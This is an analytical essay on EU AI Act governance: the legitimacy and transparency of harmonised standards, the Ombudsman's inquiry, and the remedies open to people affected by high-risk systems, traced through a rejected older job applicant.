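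Defenders of harmonised standards argue that private bodies have not been given a legal decision to make, because the Commission decides whether to cite each standard. *James Elliott* (2016) gives this argument some support. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone that damaged a building, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the relevant harmonised standard. The Court of Justice held that it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had initiated and monitored the work, and the essential requirements set its limits. The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court when it judged the stone's quality under contract law. By analogy, a harmonised standard on bias should not decide an applicant's discrimination claim.

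In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations sought free access to four standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission had refused because of the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that the public interest in disclosure overrode those interests, since people must be able to read the law. The ruling largely answers the complaint about the price of standards, at least for those the Commission has cited.

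Neither judgment decided whether the EU may leave choices about fundamental rights to a standards body. *James Elliott* concerned the meaning of a standard, and *Public.Resource.Org* concerned access to standards. In 2014 the Court relaxed *Meroni* somewhat when it let an EU financial agency restrict short selling, because legislation closely confined the agency's powers. But that agency is a public body, and the Act's wording on bias confines JTC 21 much less.

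The European consumer organisation BEUC wants legislators to settle in advance what standards may decide. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) lists the definition of fundamental rights among the matters standards should not decide. It also proposes that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board check new product laws for hidden delegation of lawmaking. Such a check would help more with future laws than with the AI Act, whose requirements are already in place.

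### The Commission's defence and the Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the minutes of meetings and the clients of participating consultants made public, and it asked for rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. She questioned the Commission's earlier statement, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The statement was hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, which requires the Commission to monitor these bodies' work in detail.

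The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it had responsibilities before, during and after the drafting of standards. It writes the request for the standards, and CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months, including on who takes part. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 and explain the Act to the experts, but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission will also do the final assessment itself instead of relying on outside consultants. After a standard is cited, Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, but the Commission decides whether to withdraw the standard.

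The Commission argued that JTC 21 needs members who build AI, and that companies will be the standards' main users. The Commission's own expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, but it argued that applying the same rule to JTC 21 would shut out AI providers altogether. It also maintained that *Public.Resource.Org* did not cover the minutes and drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The Commission said it held no record of the experts' employers.

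The argument about expertise is sound, but it does not justify secrecy. JTC 21 could admit a Microsoft engineer and still disclose the engineer's employer. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts from several countries had defended the same company's position, and disclosure would let people outside the committee see when this happens.

The dispute over an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is better evidence for the Commission's case. An expert interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory said large technology companies wanted to use it for quality management under the Act. The standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert feared that the standard's definition would let companies weigh human rights against profit. The Commission found the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote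 a separate European one. The Commission's oversight therefore stopped at least one choice that could have weakened protection of rights, although the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

Anjinho was still dissatisfied with the level of transparency. In April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public could see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the legal means the Commission had to obtain more openness.

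She closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. The summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so. Her finding answers the criticism that the Commission approves standards without checking them, but it does not settle the *Meroni* question, which only the Court can decide.

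### The Commission's power to write the rules itself

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" as an alternative to privately written standards. Providers that follow them get the same presumption of conformity, and those that do not must show that their own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission would adopt the specifications as a legal act, after consulting the advisory forum and with the member states' representatives voting, so a public authority would be answerable for any limit on bias.

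The 2021 draft let the Commission use this power whenever it considered standards insufficient or saw a specific concern about safety or fundamental rights. The 2024 Act allows this only if the Commission has first requested a standard and the request has failed in one of several ways, for example because the standards bodies missed the deadline or did not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or likely to be cited within a reasonable time.

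CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, but the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no current plans for common specifications. It preferred standards that reflected technical progress and a consensus between industry and society, and was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because the standards were late.

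### The first standard

CEN and CENELEC approved their first standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026 and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October. Providers can now rely on it for the presumption of conformity, but only for the matters it covers.

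Those matters concern how a company organises its work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard sets out how providers in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* adds that the standard covers measures on risk management, human oversight and data quality, and presents it as a safeguard against unfair AI. ANEC's experts contributed to the standard from the beginning.

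The benefit for fundamental rights is indirect. A company with sound procedures is more likely to look for an age gap, record it and assign someone to deal with it. But a quality management system does not determine whether 8% against 10% is acceptable. EN 18286 is one of a planned set of standards, and the harder choices about data and bias belong in others. If the Commission has not cited a standard on those subjects by December 2027, when the rules for hiring software take effect, the company will have to interpret Article 10 itself, with whatever guidance the Commission has issued by then.

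## Complaints, explanations and remedies for affected people

If the company misjudges its age gap, older applicants lose interviews. Under the 2021 draft, the market surveillance authority would have learned of the problem mainly from businesses. Employers had to report new risks and malfunctions to the provider, which had to report them to the authority. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that applicants had no right to complain to the authority or to sue the provider or employer for breaking the rules. At most, an applicant could argue in an ordinary negligence case that the Act's standards showed how careful a company should be. The EU's data protection bodies called the draft's omission of affected individuals a "blind spot".

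The gap also affected enforcement, because companies with duties under the draft could challenge an authority's decisions, but nobody could challenge an authority that did nothing. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, people can do both. Complaints have shaped data protection law. One that Max Schrems made as a law student led the Court of Justice in 2015 to strike down the EU's main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Regulators had still been slow to enforce the GDPR, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected enforcement of the AI Act to be worse. They also objected that market surveillance authorities, unlike data protection authorities, need not be independent of government, even though they would have to examine the government's own welfare software.

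### Impact assessments by deployers

Article 27, which the draft did not contain, requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

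A city council that uses a high-risk AI system to rank job applicants must first assess its impact on fundamental rights under Article 27, but an ordinary private employer need not. The article does not forbid a deployer from using a system after finding a serious risk. Affected people have no right to see the full assessment. Public authorities must put a summary in the EU database, but not for systems used in policing, migration, asylum or border control.

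*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum standard, so public authorities may examine a system more strictly before using it. By contrast, the Act fully harmonises providers' duties so that products can circulate freely. If the paper is right, a council could refuse software with a valid CE marking on the basis of its own stricter assessment.

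The Omnibus, published as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection impact assessments in the fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27. It also requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire, with an automated tool, to simplify the work. Article 27 will apply from December 2027, with the other high-risk rules.

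### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Article 77 of the 2024 Act lets national bodies that enforce rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, demand the documentation for an Annex III system if they need it for their work. If the documentation is not enough to tell whether the system has breached someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The 2021 draft already included both powers.

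The Omnibus extended this power from documentation on Annex III systems to "any information or documentation" that exists under the Act. But an equality body must now request the material from the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the company where necessary and must act "without undue delay". The body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

This arrangement needs a functioning authority in every country. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that, a year after the deadline, several member states had still not appointed authorities for some AI systems. Only five had notified a final single point of contact, and three more notifications were waiting for a national decision.

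An equality body's findings can matter even if the provider has followed every rule. If an authority finds that a compliant high-risk system still endangers fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove the risk (Springlex, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*). It must first consult the relevant rights body. The CE marking therefore doesn't protect a provider from an order to change its product. An applicant can bring her case to an equality body, but Article 77 doesn't oblige that body to take it up.

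### Complaints to the market surveillance authority

Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the market surveillance authority. The article is new in the adopted Act, and the Omnibus did not change it. Complainants need no special interest in the matter, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out, so a trade union or a journalist could complain about software that was never used on them.

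The authority's duties are much lighter. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, the authority must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures, in line with the EU's general market surveillance regulation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2021 that this regulation required authorities to have complaint procedures but let them treat a complaint like any other source of information. Article 85 therefore gives people an express right to complain but adds little to what the authority must do afterwards.

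Under the GDPR, an authority must tell the complainant about the progress or outcome of the complaint within three months. If it doesn't, or if she disagrees with its decision, she can take it to court. The AI Act contains no such right. National administrative law may let her sue an inactive authority, but this will vary by country.

Product-market law can give outsiders stronger remedies than the AI Act does. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had recommended the EU's timber regulation as a model because it directed authorities to try to follow up "substantiated concerns" from outsiders. Its successor, the deforestation regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires authorities to assess such concerns diligently. It also lets people with a sufficient interest ask a court to review an authority's failure to act. Legislators adopted it a year before the AI Act, so they evidently did not think a market-access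 law had to exclude remedies for outsiders.

In most areas, including hiring, the AI Office has replaced national authorities as the supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus lets the Office use its investigative powers in response to an Article 85 complaint. If the Office declines a request from a national authority, it must give reasons within four months, but it has no such duty towards an individual.

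The legislators strengthened the independence of supervisory authorities, but only partly. The draft required authorities to be objective and impartial, and Article 70 of the adopted Act also requires them to exercise their powers "independently". For AI used in policing, migration, justice and elections, the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees of independence. Those guarantees do not extend to welfare, education or hiring, where a government department may be the supervisor. Their absence matters much more when the department inspects another ministry's benefits system than when it inspects a private employer's software.

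### The right to an explanation

Article 86, also new in 2024, is the only one of these provisions that gives an individual a claim against the organisation that made a decision about her. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, she has this claim only if the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

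Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already grants the same right. The GDPR gives people information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a commentary arguing that Article 86 would have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right and the article covers only high-risk systems. This seems too pessimistic for hiring, where a recruiter usually takes part in the decision. The recruiter's involvement often puts the decision outside the GDPR's rule but not outside Article 86.

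In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC wants explanations good enough for people to challenge the decision. Article 86 doesn't guarantee that. It sets no deadline for the answer and doesn't oblige the employer to reconsider. The explanation also covers only one person's case, so an applicant could get an accurate explanation of her own ranking and still not learn of the age gap.

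It is also uncertain when people can first use the right. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not expressly postpone Article 86. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Also, the exemption in Article 111 for unchanged systems already on the market covers "operators", which include deployers. Read literally, it means an employer using an older, unchanged ranking tool owes applicants no explanation under the Act even in 2028. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since its main purpose is to spare providers from redesigning and recertifying old products.

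Penalties for ignoring a request for an explanation will mostly depend on national law, because the Act's list of infringements with EU-wide maximum fines omits Articles 86 and 27. The Omnibus changes this only where the AI Office supervises, by letting the Office fine companies for breaching any applicable provision.

### Representative actions

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius complained that consumer groups had no rights under the draft. Article 110 of the adopted Act addresses this by adding the Act to the list of laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions. Approved organisations can ask a court to stop a business from breaching the Act and, where EU or national law provides for it, to order compensation. The Omnibus brought the starting date forward by a few days, to 27 July 2026.

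The directive protects consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. A consumer group could use it against a bank whose credit-scoring software breached the Act. A job applicant would probably not count as a consumer in relation to the employer, and a benefit claimant faces a similar difficulty because a welfare office is not normally a trader. The directive gives organisations a procedure for pursuing claims but creates no new right to damages, so any claim for damages must have a basis in other law.

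### One rejected applicant and four laws

Suppose that in March 2028 a 56-year-old engineer applies to a private company that uses the hiring software. The software ranks her 140th of 400 applicants. The recruiter interviews the top 20 and sends everyone else a standard rejection. The software first came onto the market after December 2027, so the high-risk rules apply to it.

| Law | Whom she can act against | What she can obtain | What she must show |
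|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The employer, or the provider through a complaint | An explanation; perhaps an investigation | A significant decision based on the ranking; for a complaint, grounds to suspect an infringement |
| GDPR | The employer; the data protection authority | Her data, sometimes an explanation and human review, and compensation | For compensation, an infringement that caused her damage |
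| Equality law | The employer | Compensation or another national remedy | Facts that suggest discrimination, which the employer must then disprove |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | The software's manufacturer | Compensation | A defect that caused injury, property damage or loss of private data |

An older job applicant who is rejected after software ranks her may not know that software was involved. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. She can then ask the employer for an explanation. The employer might reply that the ranking determined who was interviewed and that recent qualifications counted heavily. That could point to age discrimination, because older applicants tend to have older qualifications. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which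 may inspect the provider's test reports, order a correction and impose a fine, but neither the explanation nor the complaint gives her an interview or any money.

The GDPR gives her more rights, some of which she can already use. She can demand a copy of her personal data, including her score, and should normally receive it within a month. She has stronger rights if the ranking in effect made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score was an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. She could make a similar argument and ask for a human review if the recruiter never looked at the 380 lower-ranked applications. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court added that people must receive a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the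 authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

She can also sue the employer under the GDPR for financial loss or for non-material damage such as distress. But she must prove that damage occurred, because the Court ruled in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation.

Equality law comes closest to addressing her grievance. The EU's employment equality directive of 2000 covers recruitment. If she establishes facts that suggest age discrimination, the employer must prove there was none, or justify the ranking. Those facts are hard to obtain. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a 45-year-old engineer born in Russia without an interview. The Court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, although the company's refusal to disclose any information could count against it.

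Article 86 improves on *Meister*, since the employer must now explain at least part of the decision. However, Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation, so it could arrive after the time limit for a discrimination claim, which can be short. In *Bulicke* (2010), the Court accepted in principle a German rule that gave rejected applicants two months to claim, provided that the period did not start before they knew of the discrimination.

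The revised Product Liability Directive does not help the engineer. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, including software, and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent the harm. But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Its recitals exclude claims for discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss. A patient injured by faulty AI in a scanner can therefore use breaches of the AI Act to prove her case. The engineer would need to have a recognised psychological illness and prove that the software caused it.

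Another proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people in her position bring claims based on fault, including claims over discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

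### Can the Act rely on other laws for remedies?

Kaminski and Selbst argue that the adopted Act still contains "no individual right of redress". They contrast it with the GDPR, under which a dissatisfied complainant can sue the data protection authority and the national court can refer questions to the Court of Justice. The AI Act's institutions oversee products on the market and do not hear cases about rights, so the Court's role is less clear.

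Kaminski and Selbst acknowledge in a footnote that national courts might enforce some provisions directly. Article 86 is the best candidate, because it specifies who has the right, who must fulfil it and what they must provide. The engineer could probably ask a court to order an explanation. But Kaminski and Selbst are right that the Act gives her no express claim to compensation or a new decision.

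It is harder to predict whether she could sue the provider for breaching its duties, such as the duty to examine data for bias, because the Court has reached different results under other product rules. In *Schmitt* (2017), a woman with defective breast implants sued the notified body that had audited the manufacturer. The Court held that the medical devices directive aimed to protect patients but did not itself entitle them to damages from that body, and left the question to national law. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), by contrast, it held that vehicle approval rules also protected individual buyers, so countries had to let them claim compensation for illegal emissions software. The engineer bought nothing from the provider, but she could argue that the AI Act's rules on bias exist to protect people like her, since the Act names the protection of fundamental rights among its purposes.

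The European Commission's *Recital 170* gives the legislators' view that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people harmed by AI, and that the right to complain adds to them. The articles are consistent with this view, since the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces leaves data protection and consumer law in place. A claimant who could already prove age discrimination under equality law would gain little from a second right to compensation for it.

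Most claimants can't prove their case because the company holds the evidence. The Act helps by requiring companies to create and keep much of this evidence. Providers must document their tests for bias, and deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. A lawyer who knows from the Act which documents a provider must hold can make a more precise request for disclosure. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), the Austrian Sozialministerium's guide for companies, describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or going to court.

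But the Act gives the engineer no right to see the test reports. An equality body can obtain them through Article 77, but it must respect confidentiality, and the Act does not make clear how much it may pass on to her. If the case is slow, the employer may have lawfully deleted the logs by the time they are needed. The legislators' answer is therefore most convincing in countries with a strong equality body. Two EU directives adopted in 2024 required member states, by June 2026, to give these bodies independence, adequate resources and the power to act in court. In a country that has done so, an equality body could obtain the provider's figures, show the age gap and support her claim. In other countries, she may not have enough evidence to use the rights she has under several laws.

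The adopted Act resolves the 2021 criticism about the "blind spot", since its scope now expressly includes "affected persons" and Article 86 gives them their own right. It resolves the criticism about collective action for consumers, but not for most workers and benefit claimants. The new right to complain and the stronger wording on independence are partial fixes, because authorities can still set a complaint aside and need full guarantees of independence only in some fields. The Act still creates no express right to sue for a breach of its requirements and no right to take an inactive authority to court, and the Omnibus added neither.
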